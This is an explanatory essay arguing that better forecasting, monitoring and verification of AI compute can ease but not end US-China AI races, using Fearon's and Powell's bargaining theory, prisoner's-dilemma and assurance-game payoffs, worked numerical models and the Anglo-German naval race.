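# The case that better information and verification will not end AI races

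## What better information is expected to do, and where skeptics say it fails

An AI race is a competition in which states or firms speed up AI development, sacrificing some safety, because they fear that a rival will reach advanced AI first. Many plans for a safe transition to advanced AI are based on the idea that such races result largely from ignorance. The rivals do not know how dangerous the technology is, how far the other side has got, or whether the other side would keep a promise to slow down, so each assumes the worst and hurries. If this is right, better forecasts and better ways to check promises should remove much of the reason to race. Skeptics doubt that ignorance is the main cause. They draw mostly on the theory of war and on the history of arms control, where rivals have sometimes known a good deal about each other and kept arming.

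### The hopeful argument

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the case for optimism in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). AI forecasting systems with strong track records could give rival parties a shared view of the future. Negotiation tools could find deals that diplomats miss for lack of time, and could take each side's secrets into account without revealing them. AI systems could also improve treaty verification, or serve as inspectors that both sides trust not to leak. Forethought observes that sometimes every decision-maker would welcome an agreement and holds back only because they doubt the others would keep it.

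Later papers describe specific tools. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes software that compares a rival's reported action with public records and lists the likely motives behind it. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a confidential auditor. Two organisations agree on a list of questions, and an AI system then reads all the data of the organisation being inspected, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and reports its answers along with a judgement of how good its access was. The auditor's copy of the data is then deleted. Forethought concedes that the really useful versions may need to be very reliable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also says that advanced AI could promote cooperation by providing information and helping to monitor arms control, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that verification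 and enforcement would make many forms of cooperation between rivals more likely.

The hope that better information will end AI races rests on three premises, and a skeptic needs to refute only one. The first is that both rivals would do better under mutual restraint than in a race. The second is that they fail to show restraint because they are mistaken or unsure about the danger, each other's strength, or compliance. The third is that AI tools can remove this error and doubt on terms both sides would accept.

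Checking compliance has two parts, monitoring and verification. Monitoring means collecting information about what another party is doing, as when a satellite photographs the power lines running into a new data centre. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping an agreement, as when inspectors conclude that the data centre holds as many chips as its owner declared.

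In late 2026, companies in the United States and China are racing to build more capable AI systems, and both governments treat the lead as a strategic asset. VOA, the American broadcaster, reports that President Trump does not want to share that lead, and that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips. The two governments have agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, which falls far short of limiting development. Proposals for such a limit mostly concern computing power, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that each side's declared uses of large-scale computing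 follow the rules and confirming that nobody has undeclared ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training runs would take place only in audited clusters.

### Fearon's three explanations

The idea that ignorance causes costly conflict has a precise form in political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, since both lose something by fighting. In his simplest example, two parties must divide $100. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both do better under any division that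 gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two states c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, then both prefer peace under any settlement that gives A a share between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. Such a range exists whenever war is costly, the states do not favor all-or-nothing gambles, and they can divide the stakes. If they fight anyway, something must have kept them from reaching a settlement in that range, and Fearon considers three possible explanations.

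One is private information, meaning facts about its own strength, plans or resolve that one side has reason to misstate and the other does not know. For example, a laboratory may know that its unreleased model is weaker than its rivals think, and choose not to correct them. Suppose both parties to the $100 dispute are certain of victory. Each now values fighting at $80, so no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so the gap must come from facts that only one side holds. Talking does not close the gap, because each side gains by exaggerating. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost sure of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence on both armies, but could not use it to win concessions,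 because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

In a commitment problem, by contrast, a deal would benefit both sides, but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it once its power or incentives change. For example, two states might both gain from a pause in AI development, while each expects the other to resume in secret at the first chance of pulling ahead. Fearon's main case is preventive war. In a version of his model with illustrative numbers, two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, forever, and value each year's prize at nine-tenths of the previous year's. The rising state's chance of winning a war is 30 percent now and will be 80 percent from next year on, and a war costs the declining state 1. If the declining state attacks now, it has a 70 percent chance of winning a stream worth 10, so it can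 expect 6 after subtracting the cost of war. If it waits, the most the rising state can do is hand over the whole prize this year. From next year the rising state will leave it only 0.1 a year, just enough to keep it from fighting, so waiting is worth 1.9 in total. The declining state therefore attacks, although both states would have been better off than in war if they had permanently given 65 percent of the prize to the declining state and 35 percent to the rising one. In general, the declining state attacks whenever δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>, where δ is the weight on next year's prize, p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and c<sub>B</sub> is the declining state's cost of war.

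Each state in this example knows the other's strength and motives exactly. The rising state would gladly promise the 35-to-65 division, but nothing could hold it to that promise afterwards. The example does not show how often this problem has been decisive. Fearon thinks German fear of Russia's growing army made Berlin more willing to risk a general war in 1914, but he doubts that this fear alone caused the war.

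The last candidate is an indivisible stake, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon finds it the least convincing, because states can usually add side payments, link the dispute to other issues, or draw lots. AI supremacy may be indivisible in the same way, but the winner could in principle compensate the loser. The loser would have no way to enforce that agreement, however, which is the commitment problem again.

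In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, a country that builds a huge computing cluster to defend its networks also gives its neighbour a reason to build one. Fearon argues that the dilemma cannot explain war by itself, because it does not explain why the two sides fail to strike a bargain, but he accepts that it may well foster arms races. This matters here because his theory is about war and extends to AI races only by analogy. The analogy holds to the extent that racing, like war, leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made.

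Better information directly removes only the first of Fearon's three obstacles, private information. Monitoring can still ease a commitment problem by revealing a broken promise early enough for the other side to respond, but much of that effect comes from the promised response.

### What information would have to accomplish

A true finding can end a race only if several conditions hold, and each of the main skeptical arguments denies one of them. The information has to bear on whatever is causing the race, and the parties must be able to obtain it without endangering themselves. It must arrive while a response is still possible, and leaders have to believe it and act on it. Finally, the two sides' aims must be compatible enough that they could reach a deal if both were well informed.

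Skeptics who start from the commitment problem deny that ignorance is the main cause of conflict. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two principal mechanisms, private information and commitment problems, to advanced AI and gives more weight to commitment. If it is right, even a perfect forecast would address only the less important cause.

Obtaining the information safely is partly an engineering problem. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking how a state uses its AI chips, from security features inside the chips to interviews with staff. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the hardware methods until much more research is done. A harder objection, which good engineering would not remove, is that monitoring can reveal more than it needs to. In *Proving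 the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) points out that a monitor who needs chip inventories and network traffic to confirm the size of a training run may also learn how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring anyone to expose secrets, but Daley regards it as conjecture whether monitoring the largest AI clusters can do this against a hostile state.

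Governments also disbelieve true statements. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and Fearon finds that such warnings hardly changed opinion in Berlin. An AI-generated assessment is a forecast, risk estimate or finding about a rival's conduct that is produced mainly by an AI system. It would not come from the rival, which should make it easier to believe. Forethought nevertheless calls trust a central challenge for such tools, and expects automated analysis to give everyone more reason to reveal facts selectively. It admits that a party will sometimes do better by misrepresenting its position, even with a neutral AI mediator.

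Leaders who believe a finding may still decline to act on it. Forethought notes that a new analytic tool needs someone inside the organisation who will stake their reputation on it. Governments must also decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. According to Daley, both figures were political judgements about tolerable uncertainty, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the powers signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

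Verification may also come too late. Daley writes that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished the model and copied it, they have information but no warning. Gan, an economist, models this problem with computing power that keeps growing during a pause, so that a cheater needs less and less time to reach the frontier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a similar worry, that agreements based on verification alone would become unstable and dangerous if key states thought a sudden defection was plausible.

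Daley writes, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." A state that expects a durable monopoly from its lead has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival. In the extreme case, called deadlock, at least one side prefers the race to mutual restraint, even if that restraint is perfectly verified. Fearon's argument is difficult for skeptics to use here, because he denies that rational states face deadlock over war if they can divide the stakes and dislike ruinous gambles. Anyone who sees a deadlock over AI therefore needs to explain which of those conditions fails.

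One failure can also cause another. In Daley's account, a state that fears spying restricts inspectors, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement then cite that doubt to demand inspections more intrusive than those the state first feared.

### The strong claim and the moderate one

Skepticism about information can be strong or moderate. The strong claim is that information is useless because rivals who want to race will do so whatever they learn. None of the writers discussed here, Daley, Gan and Fearon, defends it. Daley and Gan hold the moderate claim, that information can help restrain a race but cannot end one unless the other conditions also hold. Fearon, who was writing about war, supplies the theoretical basis for this claim.

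There are good reasons not to dismiss better information as useless. If private information causes some conflicts, credible disclosure should prevent some of them. Gan's model shows that information can matter even when the problem is commitment. In his worked example, which uses numbers he calls illustrative, two countries can sustain a voluntary pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes a voluntary pause unsustainable from the start. Daley comes closest to rejecting better monitoring when he argues that a technically better monitor can narrow the room for agreement because it can also be used to spy more effectively. Yet he also recommends joint testing of monitoring systems, which suggests he does not think they are useless.

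Most advocates of verification accept the moderate claim too, at least in part. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists the need for substantial political will among the barriers to its proposals. The remaining dispute is over whether that will must come first. The same report suggests that effective verification could help bring about agreements, as it has before, and Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that investing in verification now can shape what is politically possible later. Daley himself provides the best precedent for this view. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and he takes this as evidence that shared technical work can precede political agreement.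 He adds that the group worked within existing arms-control institutions, and that there will not be two decades to do the same for AI.

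## Why rivals can race with full information

Two states can know everything about each other and still race. In the simplest model of this, each chooses between racing and restraint, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows how a state might rank them, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Its rival ranks them the same way from its own side. Only the order matters, so a 4 is not twice as good as a 2.

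| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival restrains itself | 4 | 3 |
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains itself and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that knows its rival will hold back gets a payoff of 4 from racing and 3 from restraint, so it races. If it knows the rival will race, it gets 2 from racing and 1 from restraint, so it still races. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Neither state has made a mistake or lacks information. Better monitoring would not change the result, because racing is the better choice whatever the monitoring reveals. Both states also already know that a race is worse for them than mutual restraint, so a better forecast of the danger would not change the result either, unless it changed how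 the states rank the outcomes.

In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, a state prefers mutual restraint even to a lead, and races only because it fears that its rival will. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other. Information can therefore end a race in this game. If inspectors report that the rival's data centres are within the agreed limits, a state has good reason to stay within them too. Forethought had this game in mind when it described decision-makers who would all welcome an agreement and stay out of it only because they doubt the others.

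A government cannot observe how its rival ranks the outcomes, so it may not know which game they are playing. A rival that would exploit the government's restraint has a strong incentive to claim that it would show restraint too.

### Offence, defence and what a rival can see

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis asked when states that want only security can avoid arming against each other. He argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others, when mutual cooperation benefits them greatly and mutual conflict does them great harm, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Two other conditions determine how severe the security dilemma is.

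Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's forces and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis suggested asking how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If the answer is less than a dollar, both states can be secure at once and an arms build-up tends to die down. If it is more, a state must answer each increase with a larger one. He also asked whether a state does better to strike first or to wait with the forces it has, since an advantage in striking first makes a crisis much more dangerous.

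The other condition is whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. If they do, a state can show that it is not planning a conquest by building fortresses, which can't be used to invade, and a state that buys offensive weapons gives its neighbours some warning. Jervis thought the worst situation was one in which offence has the advantage and the two kinds of forces look alike, because a peaceful state must then arm as an aggressor would. He thought the safest was one in which defence has the advantage and the two look different.

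Whether AI favours attack is still an open question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* collects the main fears: that AI could help attackers invent biological weapons, find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence good enough to cancel out the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The paper also reports Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence were behind them. But it points out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

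Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart. The same computing cluster can train a system that repairs software flaws and one that exploits them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing tests measure its capabilities imprecisely. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that even an AI system with no obviously threatening abilities could speed up research that has military uses. A complete and accurate list of a rival's chips would therefore leave the rival's intentions unclear. Patell and Guest discuss one possible remedy, which they consider speculative. It is an old idea from the engineer Eric Drexler called active shields, weapons with built-in constraints that let them fire only in response to an attack, so that owning them would signal a defensive purpose.

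### Which game is the AI race?

Three economists, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In their model a country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient:

U<sub>i</sub> = m<sub>i</sub> − ψm<sub>j</sub>

Here U<sub>i</sub> is the security of country i, m<sub>i</sub> and m<sub>j</sub> are the capabilities of the two countries, and ψ is the rivalry coefficient, which is positive. The model also assumes that aligning AI systems with human intentions slows the growth of capability. A country that pauses to improve safety therefore loses ground if its rival carries on. Catalini and colleagues conclude that both countries will cut alignment to the lowest workable level, a result that does not depend on hidden information.

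The result depends heavily on the formula having no term for catastrophe, so by assumption a country that builds an uncontrollable system loses no security. Any country with these aims would neglect alignment even if it had no rival, because in the formula alignment only slows it down. The formula also does not always produce a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country reaches a capability of 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. With a rivalry coefficient of 0.5, each country scores 3 if both hold back and 5 if both race, so both are better off racing. Mutual restraint becomes an outcome that both would prefer but cannot reach only when the coefficient is above 1, meaning that a country minds its rival's gains more than it values its own. Catalini and colleagues justify their formula by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk while misalignment is a prospective one. Some governments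 may well think this way, but the model does not show that they are right to.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma. They start with the payoffs they attribute to people who favour racing: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. They then make three changes.

- They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. A race adds to several separate dangers, including preventive war and loss of control, and leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.
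- They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. A small lead may not bring dominance, and a rival that falls behind can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.
- They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers and cooperation might also make war less likely.

The result is an assurance game. The authors advise against taking the numbers at face value, but on those numbers a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Information that raises this estimate above one in three could then stop a race.

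The last change to the payoffs matters most. After the first two, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a state that races still does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so the slightest doubt about the rival is enough to make it race. The last change removes this pressure by raising the value of mutual restraint, but that higher value depends on cooperation the rivals have yet to achieve. Someone who doubts that they can achieve it will not accept the final payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to.

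Their second argument does not depend on the payoffs. In 2025, they denied that a race to human-level AI had begun, citing low government investment and the movement of talent between countries. In 2026, they wrote with Matthew Rendall in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, part of the American case for racing rests on a factual mistake, and accurate information about China would weaken that case.

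*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that either pause the development of superintelligence or race towards it with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. When the states consider catastrophe bad enough, both pause whatever the other does. When they fear it less than a rival's victory, both race, especially if they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the states may be in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

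Better forecasts therefore matter more here than in the plain prisoner's dilemma. Evidence that superintelligence would be hard to control raises the expected harm from a catastrophe, and could turn a race between two states into a game where they can trust each other. But it would have to persuade both states, and it would not have this effect on a state that thought its rival's victory worse than the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate uncertainty about the technology makes a pause rational in more situations, because neither state can be sure that a sprint would succeed. A forecast that removed this uncertainty could make racing more attractive.

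### Why a coming shift in power can defeat a deal

Two states that would both gain from a deal may still fail to make one if they expect the balance of power to change. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that political scientists had relied too much on private information to explain war. He wrote that such explanations often account poorly for long conflicts. Fighting reveals how strong each side is, so a war caused only by ignorance should end fairly soon. The same reasoning suggests that ignorance alone cannot easily explain an AI race in which rivals study each other's released models for years and keep accelerating.

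Powell traced several kinds of commitment problem, including preventive war, to a large and rapid shift in power. To keep the stronger side from using its strength now, the weaker side has to promise it at least as much over the coming years as it could secure today. If the shift is large and fast enough, the weaker side is certain to want to break that promise once it becomes the stronger one. The deal fails because both sides foresee this.

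The speed of a shift in power also matters, as the earlier example of preventive war shows. In that example, two states divide a yearly prize worth 1. The rising state's chance of winning a war jumped from 30 to 80 percent in a year, and the declining state attacked because war was worth 6 to it and waiting was worth much less. Suppose instead that the chance rises by only 4 percentage points a year. A war next year would still be worth 5.6 to the declining state, so the rising state would have to offer it a deal worth at least that much. By waiting, the declining state can therefore get up to 1 this year plus nine-tenths of 5.6, or 6.04 in total, which is slightly better than attacking. The same holds in each later year, so the rising state can reach 80 percent after 13 years without a war. The states are equally well informed in both cases, and the total shift is the same. In the first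 year, a deal is possible only if the rising state's chance of winning rises by no more than about 4.4 points.

For AI, then, the danger is a sudden lead. If AI changes the balance of power slowly, well-informed rivals can keep renegotiating terms. But if one state expects AI to give it a decisive advantage within a year or two, it would have to convince its rival now that it will show restraint later, when nobody can force it to.

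Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could credibly promise not to threaten the survival of other states, even if powerful AI enabled it to. The gains from breaking the promise could be so great that any penalty the United States accepted today would seem trivial. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders take office and power changes the people who hold it. A rival might therefore believe that American leaders are sincere today and still not trust the promise.

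Most of the usual ways of signalling good intentions fail because an aggressive state could use them too. It would gladly accept a large loss up front to look serious, since it has even more to gain than a peaceful state from avoiding a preventive attack until its lead is secure. A public pledge puts a state's reputation at risk, but voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that dominates the world may care little what other governments think of it. Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements under which a state loses something only if it breaks its word. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the chips might be worth too little to matter to a state with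 such an advantage, and that the state might be able to take them back by force.

A stronger option would be to make aggression impossible, for instance by building only AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers do not yet know how to make systems refuse reliably. A rival would also have to verify that the known systems refuse and that no secret ones exist. Better verification would therefore help with this commitment problem, but only once developers could build systems that refuse reliably.

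Patell and Guest find that restraint is hardest for the United States to demonstrate when everyone is certain it will get powerful AI first and alone. It becomes easier when rivals doubt that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use that advantage against them. Modest reassurance may then be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. Better forecasts could therefore calm rivals if they showed that a decisive advantage was unlikely, but they could also remove doubts that had helped keep the peace.

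### The Anglo-German naval race

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a good test of these arguments because much of it was public. The German Navy Law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. The laws also set the age at which Germany would replace each ship, so foreign governments could work out much of its building schedule years ahead. The British government published its naval estimates every year and defended them in Parliament.

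In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones obsolete. From then on, Britain and Germany compared their fleets by counting dreadnoughts and the faster battle cruisers that went with them. Britain's new Liberal government tried some restraint. It inherited a plan for four such ships a year but ordered only three in each of 1906 and 1907, and two in 1908. That year Germany amended its law to replace battleships after 20 years instead of 25, which meant starting four large ships a year until 1911. Britain could read the amendment as soon as Germany published it, and the amendment gave Britain a reason to build more.

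Secrecy also did harm. In the winter of 1908–09 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, learned that German shipyards had received contracts and were gathering materials before the German parliament had voted the money. It also believed Germany could now make guns and mountings much faster, and concluded that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers, possibly 21, by the spring of 1912. Germany said it would have 13, and not before late 1912. The British government asked for four ships, with an option on four more, while the opposition and much of the press demanded all eight. In July 1909 the government took up the option, citing the dreadnoughts that Austria-Hungary and Italy were planning. Germany had nine ships in service at the end of March 1912 and 13 at the end of that year, as it had said.

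A reliable inspection of German shipyards in 1909 would have corrected a serious error and might have spared Britain from building some of its four extra ships, which is good evidence that information can limit a race. But an inspection probably would not have ended this one, because Germany's published programme of four ships a year was enough to worry Britain even without any secret acceleration.

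From 1909 Britain and Germany negotiated over limits on naval building, and Britain proposed that they exchange details of the ships under construction and let naval attachés visit the yards to check them. They never reached an agreement, mainly because Germany wanted any naval deal to come with an understanding about what Britain would do in a European war. In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to try again. Germany asked Britain to promise neutrality if Germany became involved in a war, but Britain would promise only not to make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany. The Kaiser gave Haldane a copy of the next German naval bill, and the Admiralty found that it planned a larger increase in crews and in ships kept ready for action than Haldane had realised. The talks failed, and the new law raised the German target to 41 battleships. When war began in August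 1914, Britain and its dominions had 29 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service and Germany had about 17.

Powell's argument fits the dispute over neutrality fairly well. If Britain had stood aside while Germany defeated France, it would have faced a much stronger Germany afterwards, and no German promise made in 1912 could have bound that stronger Germany. The two governments' naval aims also conflicted, since Britain insisted on supremacy and Germany wanted a fleet strong enough to put pressure on Britain. The record does not show how much of the failure was due to mistrust and how much to this conflict. In either case, exchanging shipbuilding data would not have resolved the dispute.

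### How verification could change the game

A good reply to the prisoner's dilemma is that real states, unlike the rivals in the table, choose repeatedly and can respond to what they see. A state can offer to hold back for as long as its rival does. Verification makes such an offer possible, because a state cannot respond to cheating it cannot detect.

The naval race is a partial example. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that Britain would keep a lead of 60 percent in dreadnoughts over Germany's existing programme and would build two ships for every one Germany added to it. He could make this threat because the German programme was public. Early in 1913 the German navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, said he could accept a ratio of 16 to 10, and the race lost some of its urgency. Churchill's threat may not have been the only cause, since by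 then Germany was giving priority to its army.

The offer works only if a rival can discover cheating and respond quickly enough. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma numbers are real gains that each state receives every month, and each state values the next month nine-tenths as much as the present one. A state that keeps to mutual restraint gets 3 a month. One that cheats gets 4 a month until its rival responds, then 2 a month because both are racing again. Restraint is worth more if the rival takes six months or less to discover the cheating and respond, while cheating is worth more if the rival takes seven months or longer. Verification can therefore change the result by shortening the delay, without changing what either state wants.

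The calculation assumes that the rival will still be able to respond. If six months of secret work can produce a decisive lead, the cheater need not fear later retaliation, and a one-shot dilemma returns. In *Part III* of their study of security features built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) find that verification makes a deal between two states more stable by making it harder for a defector to build up a large lead. If inspectors thoroughly test one finished device in every thousand, a state that slips in 1,000 compromised devices has a 63 percent chance of being caught at that stage. A state that needed only a handful would probably get through, so they propose several independent layers of checks.

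Detection also has to lead to a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which provides information, from enforcement, which changes the payoffs. They think enforcement for advanced AI would have to be very strong and might have to respond even to small violations. They have found few concrete proposals beyond a baseline of severe economic sanctions.

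The bargain is weakest near the end of the race, when a state may think that one last effort will win it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to deploy human-level AI and finds that verifying research slows the rivals during development but adds instability in the final stage, when one of them could break out. The paper also considers making developers liable for unsafe deployment, and sharing the prize so that there is less to gain from being first. However, the winner would have to hand over the loser's share after winning, so the loser would need some guarantee of receiving it.

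## When a rival's victory seems worse than catastrophe

Inspectors can count a rival's chips and forecasters can estimate the chance of a disaster, but neither can settle how bad it would be to live in a world the rival dominates. Two governments that agree on every fact may still choose differently because one minds losing more or is more willing to take risks to win. They may also draw different estimates of the danger from the same evidence.

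### A worked example

Suppose a state gives victory in the race a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0. It gives its rival's victory a value of v, which is negative if the state would rather see a catastrophe than lose. (Some formal models of AI races include a similar measure under the name of enmity.) If both states hold back under a verified agreement, they share control of the technology, which is worth 0.5 to each, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is p, and each state wins half the time when no catastrophe occurs. If only the rival races, the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent. The state then has three values to compare:

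- Racing against a rival that also races is worth (1 − p)(0.5 + 0.5v).
- Yielding, which means holding back while the rival races, is worth 0.5v.
- Verified mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45.

The table gives the results for a state that could live with its rival's victory and for one that could not.

| Outcome | v = 0.3 | v = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race, p = 0.2 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Both race, p = 0.5 | 0.325 | 0 |
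| Both race, p = 0.8 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Verified mutual restraint | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The state yields alone | 0.15 | −0.5 |

When v is 0.3, racing beats yielding until p reaches about 0.77. The state may therefore race even though it thinks the race will probably end in catastrophe, because yielding still carries an even chance of catastrophe and offers second place at best. When p is below about 0.31, the state prefers racing even to verified restraint, so better inspection cannot break the deadlock.

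When v is −1, racing is worth 0 at every value of p, because the values of winning and losing cancel out and catastrophe also counts as 0. Yielding is worth −0.5, so no forecast would persuade this state to stop alone. Yet it prefers verified restraint to racing at every value of p, because a race that avoids catastrophe has an even chance of ending in the rival's victory, its worst outcome, and a treaty removes that chance. In general, a state is in deadlock when p is below 1 − 0.9/(1 + v). This threshold reaches zero when v is −0.1, so there is no deadlock at that value or lower. On these numbers, a state that hates its rival more is easier to bring into a treaty.

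That result depends on even odds. If the same state expected to win nine times out of ten, racing would be worth 0.8(1 − p), and it would prefer the race to the treaty whenever p was below about 0.44. Two rivals cannot both have a 90 percent chance of winning, so a deadlock in which both expect those odds is partly due to a mistake about relative strength, which accurate information could correct. The treaty would still need verification, because if a state that races alone runs the same 50 percent risk, secretly racing against a rival that has stopped is worth 0.5, slightly more than the 0.45 it gets from complying.

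Differences over p can do as much damage as differences over v, because one optimistic state is enough to start a race. Suppose that v is 0.3 for both states, but one puts the risk that a race ends in catastrophe at 20 percent and the other at 60 percent. The first values racing at 0.52 and the treaty at 0.45, so it refuses to sign. The second would much rather have the treaty, but without one it values racing at 0.26 and yielding at 0.15, so it races too, even though it thinks catastrophe is the more likely outcome.

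A better treaty can break this deadlock. If shared control is worth 0.65 instead of 0.5, mutual restraint is worth 0.585 and the threshold drops from about 0.31 to 0.10. The optimistic state, which puts the danger of a race at 20 percent, would now sign. A state with v at 0.3 would also average 0.65 from a coin toss between victory and defeat that carried no risk of catastrophe. If sharing is as good as that coin toss, a state refuses the treaty only if it thinks a race is less dangerous than restraint. This is Fearon's point that rational states avoid deadlock when they can divide the stakes and dislike ruinous gambles. With shared control at 0.5, one of those conditions fails. Joint management may waste much of the technology's value, or the state may prefer a gamble on supremacy to a guaranteed half.

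The 50 percent risk from a lone racer is debatable, since a state with no competitor could take more care. If that risk were only 10 percent, yielding would be worth 0.27 when v is 0.3, and racing would be better only if p were below about 0.58. The deadlock thresholds would stay the same, because they depend only on how a race compares with mutual restraint.

A side that dreads its rival's victory will therefore not hold back on its own, and the treaty fails if a side thinks the risk is low. Forecasts and inspections can do little to reduce the dread, so better information can help only if it brings the two sides' estimates of the risk, p, together.

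### Would better evidence align the estimates?

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann: rational people with identical priors cannot disagree once their current estimates, and their rationality, are common knowledge. (A prior is the probability someone assigns before seeing the evidence.) When two people start from the same prior, their estimates can differ only because one has evidence the other lacks, so each should move towards the other. But if their priors differ, that alone may explain the disagreement, and neither has a reason to move. The paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and adds that it may be hard to make everyone's honest estimate common knowledge. This would be harder still for rivals who gain by bluffing.

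Suppose two states see an accident that is four times as likely if racing leads to catastrophe as if it does not. The accident raises one state's estimate of the risk from 50 to 80 percent and the other's from 2 to about 7.5 percent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet with v at 0.3 the first would now stop racing even if the other continued, while the second would refuse a verified treaty. Two more such accidents, each independent of the others, would raise the second state's estimate to about 57 percent. Enough evidence can overcome different priors, but three accidents might not happen in time, or the states might not survive them.

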